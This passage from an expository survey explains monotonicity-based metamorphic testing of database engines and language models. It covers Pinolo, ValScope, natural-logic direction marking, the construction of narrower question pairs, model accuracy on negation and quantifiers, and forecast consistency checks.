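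TLP splits a query into three, with the conditions p, NOT p and p IS NULL. Each row satisfies exactly one of these, so the three results combined should equal the result with no condition. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, report 77 faults in which a database system returned a wrong result. In one example from MySQL's public bug tracker, a query counted 25 rows, but the counts from its three parts added up to 2,525.

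Both of these relations keep p in the rewritten query. If the database system makes the same mistake with p each time, the results still agree. Hao and colleagues give an example from OceanBase, using a table with one row. The query joins two parts with UNION ALL, and the first part returns a 1 if the cotangent of 0.2 is zero. Pinolo replaced that condition with TRUE and then with FALSE:

| Condition in the first part | OceanBase's result |
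|---|---|
| COT(0.2) = 0 | 0 |
| TRUE | 1 and a 20-digit number |
| FALSE | the 20-digit number |

The cotangent of 0.2 is about 4.9, so the condition is false and the first result should be the same as the third. A tester who doesn't know this can still tell that the first result should contain everything in the third and nothing that is missing from the second. Neither is true of the actual result. The fault appears only when a query combines UNION ALL with the functions COT and BINARY. NoREC and TLP would keep all three, but Pinolo can remove COT because its relation allows the result to change.

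In 24-hour runs on MySQL, MariaDB, TiDB and OceanBase, Pinolo found 41 distinct faults, and developers confirmed 39 of them. Ten of the 39 had been in released versions for more than five years. The three earlier tools together found 14 faults. NoREC found ten of these in MariaDB, and TLP found two in MySQL and two in TiDB. These totals overstate Pinolo's advantage, because none of the earlier tools could run on all four systems. Where they did run, Pinolo's lead was largest on MySQL (14 faults against 2) and smallest on MariaDB (14 against 10).

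The count of 41 is also approximate. Pinolo produced 46,772 violations on MySQL alone, and Hao and colleagues treated violations as the same fault if they first appeared in the same release, so two unrelated faults introduced in one release would count as one.

Pinolo missed nine of the 14 faults that the other tools found, so it complements them. Newer equality relations also still find faults, especially when the two queries make the database system do very different work. In *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations*, Lyu, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewrite an INNER JOIN as the rows common to a LEFT JOIN and a RIGHT JOIN. Using this rule and two similar ones, they reported 29 issues, of which developers confirmed 27.

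### Following a change up the tree

Six of the nine faults that Pinolo missed involved aggregate functions, which reduce many rows to one value. Checking whether one result includes the other doesn't work for these functions. If one query counts 20 bridges and a narrower one counts 12, both may be right, even though the result 20 does not include the result 12.

*ValScope* (Lin, Chen and Wu, 2026) adds relations on values, so the test for this pair is whether 12 ≤ 20. For a query that groups its rows, ValScope compares each group with the group of the same name in the other result. Some of its 26 rules change only the value, not the rows. For example, replacing AVG with MAX cannot lower a value, and neither can replacing COUNT(DISTINCT c), which ignores duplicates, with COUNT(c). In one test, a query doubled the number in a table's only row and summed the results, and MySQL correctly returned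 72. When ValScope removed the doubling, MySQL returned NULL instead of 36.

ValScope makes a change first and then works out its effect on the whole query. The effect may alternate between rows and values on the way up. A narrower condition lets fewer rows through, which lowers a count, which may in turn make another condition true or false. Lin and colleagues give each operator a sign, +1 if it is order-preserving and −1 if it is order-reversing:

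| Operator | What changes | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, EXISTS, UNION, INTERSECT | rows → rows | +1 |
| NOT, NOT EXISTS | rows → rows | −1 |
| COUNT, SUM, MAX | rows → value | +1 |
| MIN | rows → value | −1 |
| x + k, for a positive constant k | value → value | +1 |
| −x | value → value | −1 |
| x > c, x ≥ c | value → rows | +1 |
| x < c, x ≤ c | value → rows | −1 |

The direction for the whole query is the product

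s = s₀ × σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₙ,

where s₀ is the effect of the change itself (+1 for more rows or a larger value, −1 for the opposite) and σ₁ to σₙ are the signs of the operators between the change and the top of the tree. If s is +1, the result grows or stays the same. If s is −1, it shrinks or stays the same.

The following query finds the cities with at most two bridges from before 1900:

```sql
SELECT name FROM cities
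WHERE (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bridges
       WHERE city = cities.name AND opened < 1900) <= 2;
```

Changing 1900 to 1850 lets fewer bridges through, so s₀ is −1. COUNT contributes +1 and "<= 2" contributes −1, which makes the product +1. The list can therefore gain cities but not lose them. For example, a city with three bridges from before 1900 may have only one from before 1850, in which case it joins the list.

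The product applies to a single path from the change to the top of the query. If a query uses the same subquery twice, once directly and once under NOT EXISTS, the two paths have opposite signs, so the overall effect has no fixed direction. ValScope's generator can produce named subqueries, which a query may use more than once, but the published algorithm follows only one path.

### When the predicted direction is wrong

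Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with this query, in which ValScope changes MAX to MIN:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (SELECT MAX(c1) AS x FROM t1) AS s
WHERE x > 100;
```

The inner query returns one number, x, so the outer query returns 1 if x is above 100 and 0 if it is not. The walk-through in the paper gets one of the signs wrong:

| Step | Sign in the walk-through | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|
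| MAX changed to MIN | −1 | −1 |
| subquery used as a table | +1 | +1 |
| x > 100 | −1 | +1 |
| COUNT(*) | +1 | +1 |
| Product | +1 | −1 |

In the walk-through, Lin and colleagues conclude that the MIN query's count must be at least as large as the MAX query's. This is false for a two-row table in which c1 contains 50 and 150. The MAX query returns 1 because the maximum is above 100, while the MIN query returns 0 because the minimum is not. Elsewhere in the paper, they discuss an almost identical pair and correctly conclude that the MIN query returns a subset of the MAX query's rows. Their table of signs also gives +1 for x > c. Since the algorithm looks up its signs in that table, the mistake may well be confined to the illustration.

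A tester who used the wrong sign would report a fault in a database system that had answered both queries correctly. The tester would also accept an impossible pair of results, 0 for the MAX query and 1 for the MIN query. Many tables would not expose the mistake, because the two counts are equal whenever all the values are on the same side of 100.

The signs are easy to get wrong. In the same table, Lin and colleagues give +1 to a subquery in the position of "x > (SELECT AVG(y) FROM t)". That would be correct on the left of the > sign, but on the right a larger average makes the condition harder to satisfy. Another of their rules assumes that a column's variance is at least as large as its standard deviation if its values are greater than 1. The values 2, 2, 2 and 3 are a counterexample, with a sample variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

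Hao and colleagues make similar slips. They describe NOT (c1 ≥ 0) as broader than NOT (c1 > 0), although the first excludes zero and the second includes it. They also write that Pinolo narrows NOT p by making p stricter, when narrowing NOT p requires making p looser. The algorithm they print handles NOT correctly but doesn't reverse the direction for "p IS FALSE", as it also should. Another of their rules treats A as narrower than A UNION B. That fails when A contains duplicates, because UNION removes them and Pinolo's definition of inclusion counts them.

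These are mistakes in the oracle, and the usual argument that a violation proves a fault does not apply to them, because it assumes that the follow-up query really does restrict the original. Hao and colleagues checked their rules by running the altered queries on several database systems. If four systems all violate a relation in the same way, the relation is more likely to be wrong than the systems. Developers provide a second check by confirming faults in the pairs that the tool reports, but a wrong sign that hides a fault produces no report.

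### What ValScope found

Lin and colleagues tested six database systems for about a month and reported 67 faults, of which developers confirmed 57. This suggests that most of the signs in the program are right. MySQL had 23 of the 67 faults. Percona, which is derived from MySQL, had ten, some of which it may have inherited. Forty-eight of the confirmed faults dated from before 2020, and the oldest was 20 years old.

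Of the confirmed faults, 43 broke a relation on values rather than on rows, and 32 required ValScope to follow an effect from rows to values or from values to rows. Subqueries appeared in 45 of the faults. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) notes that neither NoREC nor TLP can test subqueries, so this part of SQL had received less attention. The most productive changes were still simple: removing DISTINCT from a query and replacing COUNT(DISTINCT c) with COUNT(c).

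Lin and colleagues also ran six earlier tools for 24 hours on the latest versions of the systems. ValScope found 61 faults in that time. TLP found six, Pinolo and EET found three each, and PQS, NoREC and a tool that compares different plans for the same query found none. Jiang and Su's *Detecting Logic Bugs in Database Engines via Equivalent Expression Transformation* describes EET, which replaces individual expressions with equivalent ones. Some of the tools could run on only one or two of the six systems. On the four systems that Pinolo supports, ValScope found 43 faults and Pinolo found three.

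This comparison favours ValScope because it was new, whereas developers had already had years to fix the faults that the earlier tools could find. Lin and colleagues therefore checked by hand whether some of the older relations could have exposed the 61 faults. Pinolo's relation could have caught 12, the plan comparison 6, TLP's 4 and NoREC's 2. Only ValScope could detect the remaining 48. This is better evidence that relations on values expose faults that the older relations miss, though it does not show how many faults the older tools can find that ValScope cannot.

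### NULLs and empty subqueries

Most of the rules above still hold when values are missing. If the three possible outcomes of a condition are ordered false, unknown, true, AND and OR preserve the order and NOT reverses it. The exception is IS NULL. As p moves from false to unknown to true, "p IS NULL" goes from false to true and back to false, so it neither preserves nor reverses the order. Hao and colleagues avoid the problem by never putting NULLs in their tables, which also means that Pinolo cannot find faults in the handling of stored NULLs.

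NULLs can also make one query stop being narrower than another. Sternbach and Cohen (2026), in *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?*, give an example with a table of parents and children. One query returns each parent–child pair in which the child also has a child. The other returns each pair in which the parent appears as a parent in some row of the table. Without NULLs, the second query returns every pair, because each pair's own row meets the condition, so the first query is narrower. But suppose Alice's parent is unknown and Alice has a son, Bob. The first query returns Alice with a NULL for her parent. The second does not, because it has to match the parent's name with itself, and in SQL NULL does not equal NULL.

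Deciding whether one query is always narrower than another is very hard in general once NULLs are allowed. For this small pair, the standard method requires checking 64 trial databases, which Sternbach and Cohen reduce to two. Pinolo and ValScope avoid this decision by building the second query from the first with a rule whose effect is known. The rules may still need adjusting for each system, because some systems treat NULL as an empty string or zero (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

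Empty subqueries cause a different failure. Changing ANY to ALL looks like a safe way to narrow a query, because exceeding every value seems harder than exceeding one. But if the subquery returns nothing, there is no value to exceed. A comparison with ANY is then false, as EnterpriseDB's *Subquery expressions v16* explains, while MySQL's manual gives TRUE for ALL. Suppose t contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3:

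```sql
SELECT n FROM t WHERE n > ANY (SELECT n FROM t WHERE n > 5);  -- no rows
SELECT n FROM t WHERE n > ALL (SELECT n FROM t WHERE n > 5);  -- 1, 2, 3
```

Both results are correct, yet the "narrower" query returns more.

Hao and colleagues do not guard against this. They claim to prove that their relation holds whenever the tables contain no NULLs, but the example above has no NULLs and is a counterexample. Empty subqueries are likely to be common in Pinolo's tests, because the tables have at most 30 rows and one rule replaces a condition with FALSE. If the developers judged the 39 confirmed faults correctly, none of them is a false alarm of this kind, but some of the tens of thousands of unsubmitted violations might be. A simple fix is to change ANY to ALL only after checking that the subquery returns at least one row.

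Database systems have made the same mistake. MySQL's *Bug #48190 Error processing ALL subqueries on empty sets* describes a query that used ALL to compare 20 rows with an empty subquery. Under the SQL standard, the query should have returned all 20 rows, but MySQL returned none. A tester relying on the faulty rule would have accepted MySQL's result and reported a bug in a system that followed the standard.

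### Totals, groups and functions without a direction

SUM has a sign of +1 only if the numbers are not negative. If a table holds profits of 10 and 4 and a loss of 6, the total is 8, and removing the loss raises it to 14. ValScope therefore fixes the sign of certain columns when it generates the data. AVG has no sign even then, because removing a low number raises the average and removing a high one lowers it.

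GROUP BY can break the relation when a tester adds it to a query for a single total, as with CERT's rule 7, and also when it is there from the start. Here is another attempt at finding cities with at most two bridges from before 1900:

```sql
SELECT city FROM bridges WHERE opened < 1900
GROUP BY city HAVING COUNT(*) <= 2;
```

Changing 1900 to 1850 can both add cities to the list and remove them, although the same product of signs as before implies that the list should lengthen. A city whose only old bridge opened in 1870 drops off the list, because GROUP BY creates no group for a city with no matching rows. A city that goes from three matching bridges to one joins the list, so neither result includes the other. The prediction holds for the earlier version of the query because that version starts from a table of cities and can count zero bridges for a city.

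Outer joins and LIMIT can break inclusion even when the number of rows does not fall. A LEFT JOIN of bridges with cities leaves blanks where a bridge's city is missing from the second table. Adding that city replaces the blanks with its details, so the old row disappears from the result. Pinolo leaves out LEFT and RIGHT JOIN for this kind of reason. ValScope includes them and gives joins a sign of +1, which is wrong for a change to the right-hand table of a LEFT JOIN. With LIMIT, widening a search for the ten oldest bridges from Budapest to the whole Danube still returns ten rows, but some of the Budapest bridges drop out.

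Some functions, such as absolute value and sine, increase over some inputs and decrease over others. ValScope cannot assign a sign to these functions, but it can treat an expression that uses one as a single unit and change something outside it. For example, SIN(x) + 2 must be larger than SIN(x). Lin and colleagues put ROUND in the same category, which seems too cautious, since rounding two numbers to the same number of digits can make them equal but cannot reverse their order.

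Rounding errors within the database system are harder to avoid. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the total. Two of Pinolo's 41 reports, the ones that developers had not confirmed, involved differences of this size. In one, a query returned 0 and its altered version returned −0, and in the other the values were 0 and −0.001. Hao and colleagues suspect that both were false alarms. ValScope treats two values a and b as equal if

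|a − b| ≤ ε₁ or |a − b| / max(1, |a|, |b|) ≤ ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small constants. Any real fault that changes a result by less than this will pass. Lin and colleagues say that with this and their other precautions they saw no persistent false alarms among the confirmed faults, but that is weak reassurance, since developers had already accepted those reports as genuine.

ValScope does not test queries that contain RAND(), which returns a random number, or NOW(), which returns the current time. Such a query can give a different result each time it runs, so a difference between two results may not come from the tester's change.

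## Building restricted questions in natural language

SQL's formal semantics defines which rows each operator returns, so tools like Pinolo and ValScope can calculate how changing a query affects its result. English questions have no such definition. Before a tester can call one question narrower than another, someone has to interpret both, and the language model under test may interpret them differently.

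People disagree about meaning too. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reproduces a pair in which the first sentence is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the second is that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Twenty-five people thought the second sentence followed, 26 saw a contradiction and 49 chose neither. The pairs in ChaosNLI had already divided earlier annotators and were selected for that reason, so most sentences are clearer than these.

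A tester doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) discusses the sentence "Most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home." It is unclear whether someone who knows two foreign languages but speaks only one of them at home counts. But on any reading, the sentence entails that most Americans who know a foreign language speak it at home or at work. A pair of questions is therefore safe if the order holds on every sensible reading, as long as the model reads both questions the same way.

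### Four kinds of answer

The relation that a tester can check depends on the kind of answer:

| Answer | Broader question | Narrower question | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Which bridges cross the Danube? | Which railway bridges cross the Danube? | The narrower list is a subset of the broader one |
| Count | How many bridges does Vienna have? | How many footbridges does Vienna have? | The narrower count is no larger |
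| Probability | How likely is rain in Linz tomorrow? | How likely is rain in Linz tomorrow morning? | The narrower probability is no larger |
| Existence | Does Ulm have a bridge from before 1900? | Does Ulm have a stone bridge from before 1900? | A yes to the narrower question requires a yes to the broader one |

All four relations come from the same fact. If A is the set of things that fit the broader question and A′ is the set of things that fit the narrower one, then A′ ⊆ A. So |A′| ≤ |A|, and A has a member whenever A′ does. For probabilities, the sets contain possible outcomes instead of bridges, and P(A′) ≤ P(A).

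The existence rule is the weakest of the four because it excludes only one of the four possible pairs of answers, no to the broader question with yes to the narrower one. A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass three times out of four.

When a yes/no question compares two counts, the two sides of the comparison have opposite monotonicity, as they do in SQL and in the formal logics of *Interleaving Logic and Counting* (2025). For example, a tester might start with the question "Does Budapest have at least as many bridges as Vienna?" Restricting the Budapest side to stone bridges cannot change the correct answer from no to yes, and restricting only the Vienna side cannot change it from yes to no.

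### Words that preserve or reverse order

Many other English words affect the direction. Natural logic is the study of inferences people can draw from the wording of a sentence without translating it into a formal language. Much of it concerns quantifiers such as "every" and "no", which take two arguments. In "Every bridge has a footpath", the first argument is "bridge" and the second is "has a footpath".

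"Every" reverses order in its first argument. Restricting "bridge" to "stone bridge" gives "Every stone bridge has a footpath", which is easier to satisfy than the original. It preserves order in its second argument, because "Every bridge has a lit footpath" is harder to satisfy. "No" reverses order in both arguments. "No bridge has a footpath" entails both "No stone bridge has a footpath" and "No bridge has a lit footpath". Icard and Moss list the directions for the common quantifiers:

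| Quantifier | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|
| every | reverses | preserves |
| some, at least n | preserves | preserves |
| no, at most n | reverses | reverses |
| not every | preserves | reverses |
| most | neither | preserves |
| few | neither | reverses |
| exactly n | neither | neither |

"Most" is neither upward nor downward monotone in its first argument, because the share of bridges with some property can rise or fall when the tester restricts the question to stone bridges.

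In 1986 the logician Johan van Benthem proposed a way to find the direction at any position in a sentence, and Víctor Sánchez Valencia later worked it out in detail. As Icard and Moss describe it, the method draws the sentence as a tree and marks the whole sentence +. It then passes the mark down the tree, flipping it at each order-reversing position, much as Pinolo does with its goal for a query. A position with no direction gets a dot, and so does everything inside it.

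Consider the question "Which cities have no bridge without a footpath?" The correct list contains every city X for which the statement "X has no bridge without a footpath" is true. The marks for this statement are:

| Word | Reversing words that apply to it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| X | none | + |
| has | none | + |
| no | none | + |
| bridge | no | − |
| without | no | − |
| a | no, without | + |
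| footpath | no, without | + |

Restricting a word marked + can only remove cities from the list, as when "footpath" becomes "lit footpath". Restricting a word marked − can only add cities, as when "bridge" becomes "stone bridge". Rewording the question as the equivalent "In which cities does every bridge have a footpath?" confirms both predictions.

A sentence can contain two reversals without any negative word. In one of Icard and Moss's examples, "Everything which sees every cat runs", the word "cat" falls under two uses of "every" and so gets a +. The sentence entails "Everything which sees every animal runs", because anything that sees every animal also sees every cat. A tester who looked only for words like "not" and "no" would miss both reversals.

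Order-reversing and directionless positions are common. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) cites earlier work by Bill MacCartney, who found them in "if" clauses, superlatives and many ordinary words. The paper also notes that specialists still dispute the direction of some words. "Many", for example, can mean a large number or a large share. Suppose a tester changes "Do many bridges in Budapest carry trams?" to "Do many road bridges in Budapest carry trams?" The answer can change from no to yes if "many" means more than half, but not if it means more than ten.

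### Marking direction by computer

To restrict questions that people have already written, a tester needs a program that finds the direction at each word. *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) describes one that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, then applies rules for each kind of grammatical link and for particular words. On 56 sentences that linguists had marked by hand, it marked 96.5% of the words correctly. But a single wrong word can spoil a test, and the program marked every word correctly in only 87.5% of the sentences. Two older tools, ccg2mono and NatLog, did so in 44.6% and 28.0%.

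All three tools had trouble with numbers. "A dog ate two rotten biscuits" can mean exactly two or at least two, and Chen and Gao note that only context and background knowledge can determine which is meant. Their program used the "at least" reading where the linguists had chosen "exactly".

Choi tested a simpler program on a much larger set, MED, a 2019 collection of 5,382 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by one edit, and MED gives the correct direction for each edit. The program looks for words from a fixed list, such as "few", "without" and "most", and works out how much of the sentence each one affects. Its answers matched MED's for 88.3% of the pairs.

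For a tester, a wrong direction does more harm than a missing one. The program found no direction for 199 edits that had one, which would only mean losing those tests. Of the 4,906 edits to which it assigned a direction, 430 (8.8%) had a different direction or none. In 300 of these, the program treated an order-reversing position as order-preserving, so a tester who relied on it would have expected a list to shrink when it should have grown.

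This rate may not apply to everyday questions. MED contains many sentences that linguists designed to be tricky, which makes the program look worse, but Choi revised the rules twice after checking them against MED, which makes it look better. In a separate check on ordinary sentences, Choi read 150 that the program had classed as order-preserving throughout. Twelve of them (8%) contained a position that wasn't order-preserving, nearly always because of a construction deliberately left out of the rules, such as an "if" clause or a prefix like the "un-" in "unhelpful".

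### Templates and class hierarchies

A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing the questions from scratch. A template such as "How many ___ cross the Danube?" has a known direction, so a program only has to fill the gap with "bridges" and then with something narrower. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020) describes a more elaborate version, in which a small grammar generates sentences and restricts a noun by replacing it with a narrower one or by adding an adjective, a prepositional phrase ("bridges in Vienna") or a relative clause ("bridges that carry trams"). A program then translates each pair of sentences into formal logic, and a theorem prover checks that one entails the other.

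This comes close to SQL, because the grammar gives every sentence an exact meaning. But the theorem prover can only check the formulas, not whether people understand the English in the same way. The formulas for vague words like "few" were chosen to have the expected direction, so the prover could not have detected that the direction was wrong. Templates also produce repetitive questions, and a program that fills gaps blindly will produce some nonsense, so the vocabulary was limited to words that make sense together. Some adjectives also don't narrow the noun at all, as in "former bridge".

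Class hierarchies can supply narrower nouns on a much larger scale. Wikidata, a free database edited by volunteers, includes links such as "suspension bridge is a subclass of bridge". A program can follow these links to turn one template into thousands of pairs. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (Mousavi and Termehchy, 2023) proposes using such hierarchies to make models more consistent. For instance, if every employee is a person, anyone a model lists as an employee should also count as a person.

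Mousavi and Termehchy assume the hierarchy is correct, but a tester should check a sample of the links first. Volunteers make mistakes, which accumulate when a program follows several links in a row. If 99% of links were correct and errors were independent, a chain of five would be correct only about 95% of the time. A correct link can also mislead, because a class in a database doesn't always match the everyday use of its name. A botanical hierarchy puts tomatoes under fruit, but a model that leaves them out of a list of fruits on sale at a market has not made a mistake.

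Existing question sets sometimes contain usable pairs. MuSiQue is a collection of questions that take several steps to answer, such as "When did the designer of this bridge die?" *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs two-step questions like this one with their second step alone, which here means giving the model the designer's name and asking when that person died. The paper argues that a model should be no more confident of answering the whole question correctly than of answering the second step, because the whole question requires both steps.

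They consider this order guaranteed by the way MuSiQue was built, but it has exceptions. A model could pick the wrong designer, who died in the same year as the right one, and so answer the whole question correctly without knowing when the right designer died. It is still reasonable to expect the relation to hold, since such coincidences should be rare.

### Pairs written by a language model

A language model can write more varied questions than a template, but someone has to check that the narrower question is in fact narrower. Mikami and Yanaka (2026), in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, report how many machine-written pairs passed such a check. Their pairs were statements rather than questions, and all involved Japanese words for "only", "also" and similar meanings. They started with 1,041 pairs, most of them written by experts, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1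 replace the nouns and verbs while keeping the logical relation, which brought the total to 7,763.

Three native speakers without training in linguistics then judged two of the new variants of each original pair. If the majority agreed with the expected label for both, Mikami and Yanaka kept the whole family of variants. If it agreed for only one, they inspected every variant themselves, and if it agreed for neither, they discarded the family. This removed 26% of the pairs and left 5,737. It removed 20% of the pairs in which the second statement should follow from the first, which are the kind a monotonicity test needs.

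These figures are not error rates for GPT-5.1, because Mikami and Yanaka threw out some good variants along with the bad ones and kept others that nobody had checked. Some of the discarded pairs were only unnatural, and in others the native speakers may have disagreed with the expert's original label rather than with the model's new wording. Still, the losses suggest that testers should check machine-written pairs before using them.

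If a language model also does the checking, it may accept pairs whose order usually holds but has exceptions. "Suspension bridges carry cars" is a fair generalisation, though some suspension bridges are only for pedestrians. A model that took it to mean all suspension bridges would approve "How many suspension bridges cross the river?" as a narrower version of "How many road bridges cross the river?" *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on generalisations of this kind. When the correct answer was that a conclusion did not follow with certainty, the models gave it only 25% to 61% of the time.

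A small share of bad pairs can spoil a test if real violations are rare. Suppose 4% of the pairs have no guaranteed order and half of these come out in the "wrong" order. If the model breaks the relation in 2% of the good pairs, about half of the reported violations will be false alarms.

### How well models make these inferences

How well a model understands the direction of entailment affects how useful it is as a checker and how it answers questions containing words that reverse that direction. It doesn't determine whether the model's answers are consistent. A model that can judge entailment correctly in an inference test, where it sees both sentences at once, may still contradict itself in a monotonicity test, where it usually answers each question separately.

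Early models did badly on inference tests. Around 2019, researchers built MED to measure the weakness and *HELP* (2019), a set of training examples, to repair it. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) summarises their finding that models trained on the standard collections of sentence pairs treated nearly every position as order-preserving, so they usually gave the opposite of the right answer in order-reversing contexts.

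The standard training pairs were probably part of the problem, because models can learn about direction from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on Wikipedia articles. A simple classifier given a model's internal state could tell order-reversing contexts from order-preserving ones with 97% accuracy. The models also used this information to predict words like "any" and "ever", which English mostly allows only in order-reversing contexts. For example, people say "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies". The classifier was less accurate on constructions missing from its own training data, reaching only 66% on superlatives.

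Some newer models handle simple negation well. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a second statement was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B, a small model with freely available weights, was almost perfect when both statements concerned the same event. It was also right 98.9% of the time when two irrelevant statements accompanied the relevant one. Of seven models of similar size, three scored above 85% on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the two statements concerned different events and the correct answer was "impossible to determine".

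Small models have more trouble working out which part of a longer sentence a negation applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B ten worked examples and no instructions. The model was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the affected words, but only 32.6% when it had to give just the last one. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the answer format, and a tester could easily mistake this for a failure to understand negation.

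Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, compared order-preserving with order-reversing quantifiers. In one version of the test, the model saw 20 examples of whether Alice had "the desired quantity" of some objects and had to work out what the phrase meant. In the other, the prompt used the actual quantifier. These are the accuracies when the threshold was one half:

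| Model | "More than", hidden | "Less than", hidden | "More than", stated | "Less than", stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2% | 41.8% | 84.2% | 77.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6% | 44.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| K2-65B | 92.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% | 92.8% |

Both OLMo models did worse than chance on "less than" when the quantifier was hidden. Stating it nearly eliminated the gap for the two larger models. A tester's questions always state the quantifier, so the smaller gap is the relevant one, although the models Wang tested only had to compare numbers in the prompt, not recall facts.

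Negation can still cause serious errors in more complicated tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Elkins and Chun in which open-weight models judged actions in ethical dilemmas. The models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% when it contained a compound one.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. The most capable is GPT-5.2, which Mikami and Yanaka tested on their Japanese pairs. It was right 85.1% of the time overall but only 41.5% of the time when the answer depended on a presupposition, an assumption built into a sentence. Someone who says "Taro might have come too", for example, leaves open whether Taro came but assumes that somebody else did. The smaller models made similar mistakes, often with high confidence. English words like "also",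 "too" and "only" carry presuppositions as well, so a tester who wants a clear order between two questions would do better to leave them out.

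## Tests on probabilities and forecasts

A monotonicity relation can expose some bad forecasts before the outcome is known. Without one, a tester has no reference answer to check a forecast against until then, which for a forecast about 2040 means waiting until 2040. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was right. If a model gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been good.

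Let F(P) be the probability that a forecaster gives to a statement P. If P entails Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q) should hold. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 football World Cup. The model should also predict at least a 50% chance of Argentina surviving the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. The best-known instance is the conjunction rule, F(A and B) ≤ F(A), which follows because "A and B" entails A.

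The right probability, unlike a row count, depends on the forecaster's evidence. Two people who have read different newspapers can each give a reasonable forecast, even if the two forecasts together break the monotonicity rule. A single forecaster who uses the same evidence for both questions should not break it. Some forecasting systems search the web separately for each question and may find different articles. A violation still shows that the system as a whole is unreliable, but the cause may be the search rather than the model's reasoning.

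### The conjunction fallacy

People break the conjunction rule too. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, and argued that people were judging how well each option fitted the description.

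Critics, including the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, replied that many respondents may not have made an error. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "well supported by what you have told me", and in that sense the longer option is a sensible choice. Language models learn the word from people, so they may interpret it the same way. A tester can reduce this risk by asking for a number and specifying what would count as a yes, as prediction markets do, so that the question is clearly about Linda's actual job and not about how well the description fits.

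The original puzzle is a poor test of a model because it is so famous. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test in which a model called Jev compared the probability that a person had a certain occupation with the probability that the person had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original task and wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version, although the same rule settles both. It had probably learned the puzzle's answer and not the rule behind it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses an edit that changes the right answer. The description now states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement, so the usual answer of "bank teller" is wrong.

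On less familiar questions, recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models on 50 conjunction items. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never committed it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. A model can pass this test and still give inconsistent probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama also asked for the chances of success and failure in the same scenario, which should add up to 100%. The totals averaged about 95% for Opus 4.6 and about 112% for Mistral Large.

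### Forecasts that should only rise or only fall

Fluri and colleagues applied a monotonicity relation to forecasts of quantities. The number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later, because anyone who has climbed it by 2028 has also climbed it by 2032. The men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower. Fluri and colleagues built 50 such series, some by hand and some with GPT-4, whose suggestions they filtered themselves. The series covered sports records, the number of people who achieve some feat, and running totals such as the number of new medicines approved in the United States. For each series, they asked for the figure in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040.

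They put these questions to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, showed the models one worked example and told them to reason before answering. They took the median of three answers at temperature 0 and of six at temperature 0.5. The temperature setting controls how random the replies are.

To score a series, Fluri and colleagues used the rank correlation ρ between the forecasts and the years. It is 1 if the forecasts are in the right order and −1 if they are in exactly the reverse order. The size of the violation is (1 − ρ)/2, and they called it strong if it was above 0.2. These are the shares of series with a strong violation:

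| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 12% |

GPT-4's 16% is only eight of the 50 series. The score is also rough. A series with one pair of neighbouring forecasts in the wrong order scores 0.05, and a series with two such pairs scores 0.1. A forecast that the sprint record will stay the same until 2036 and then fall doesn't break the relation, but it scores about 0.15 because ties lower a rank correlation. The 0.2 threshold for a strong violation excludes all three series, including the two that break the relation, so the table probably understates how many series were out of order.

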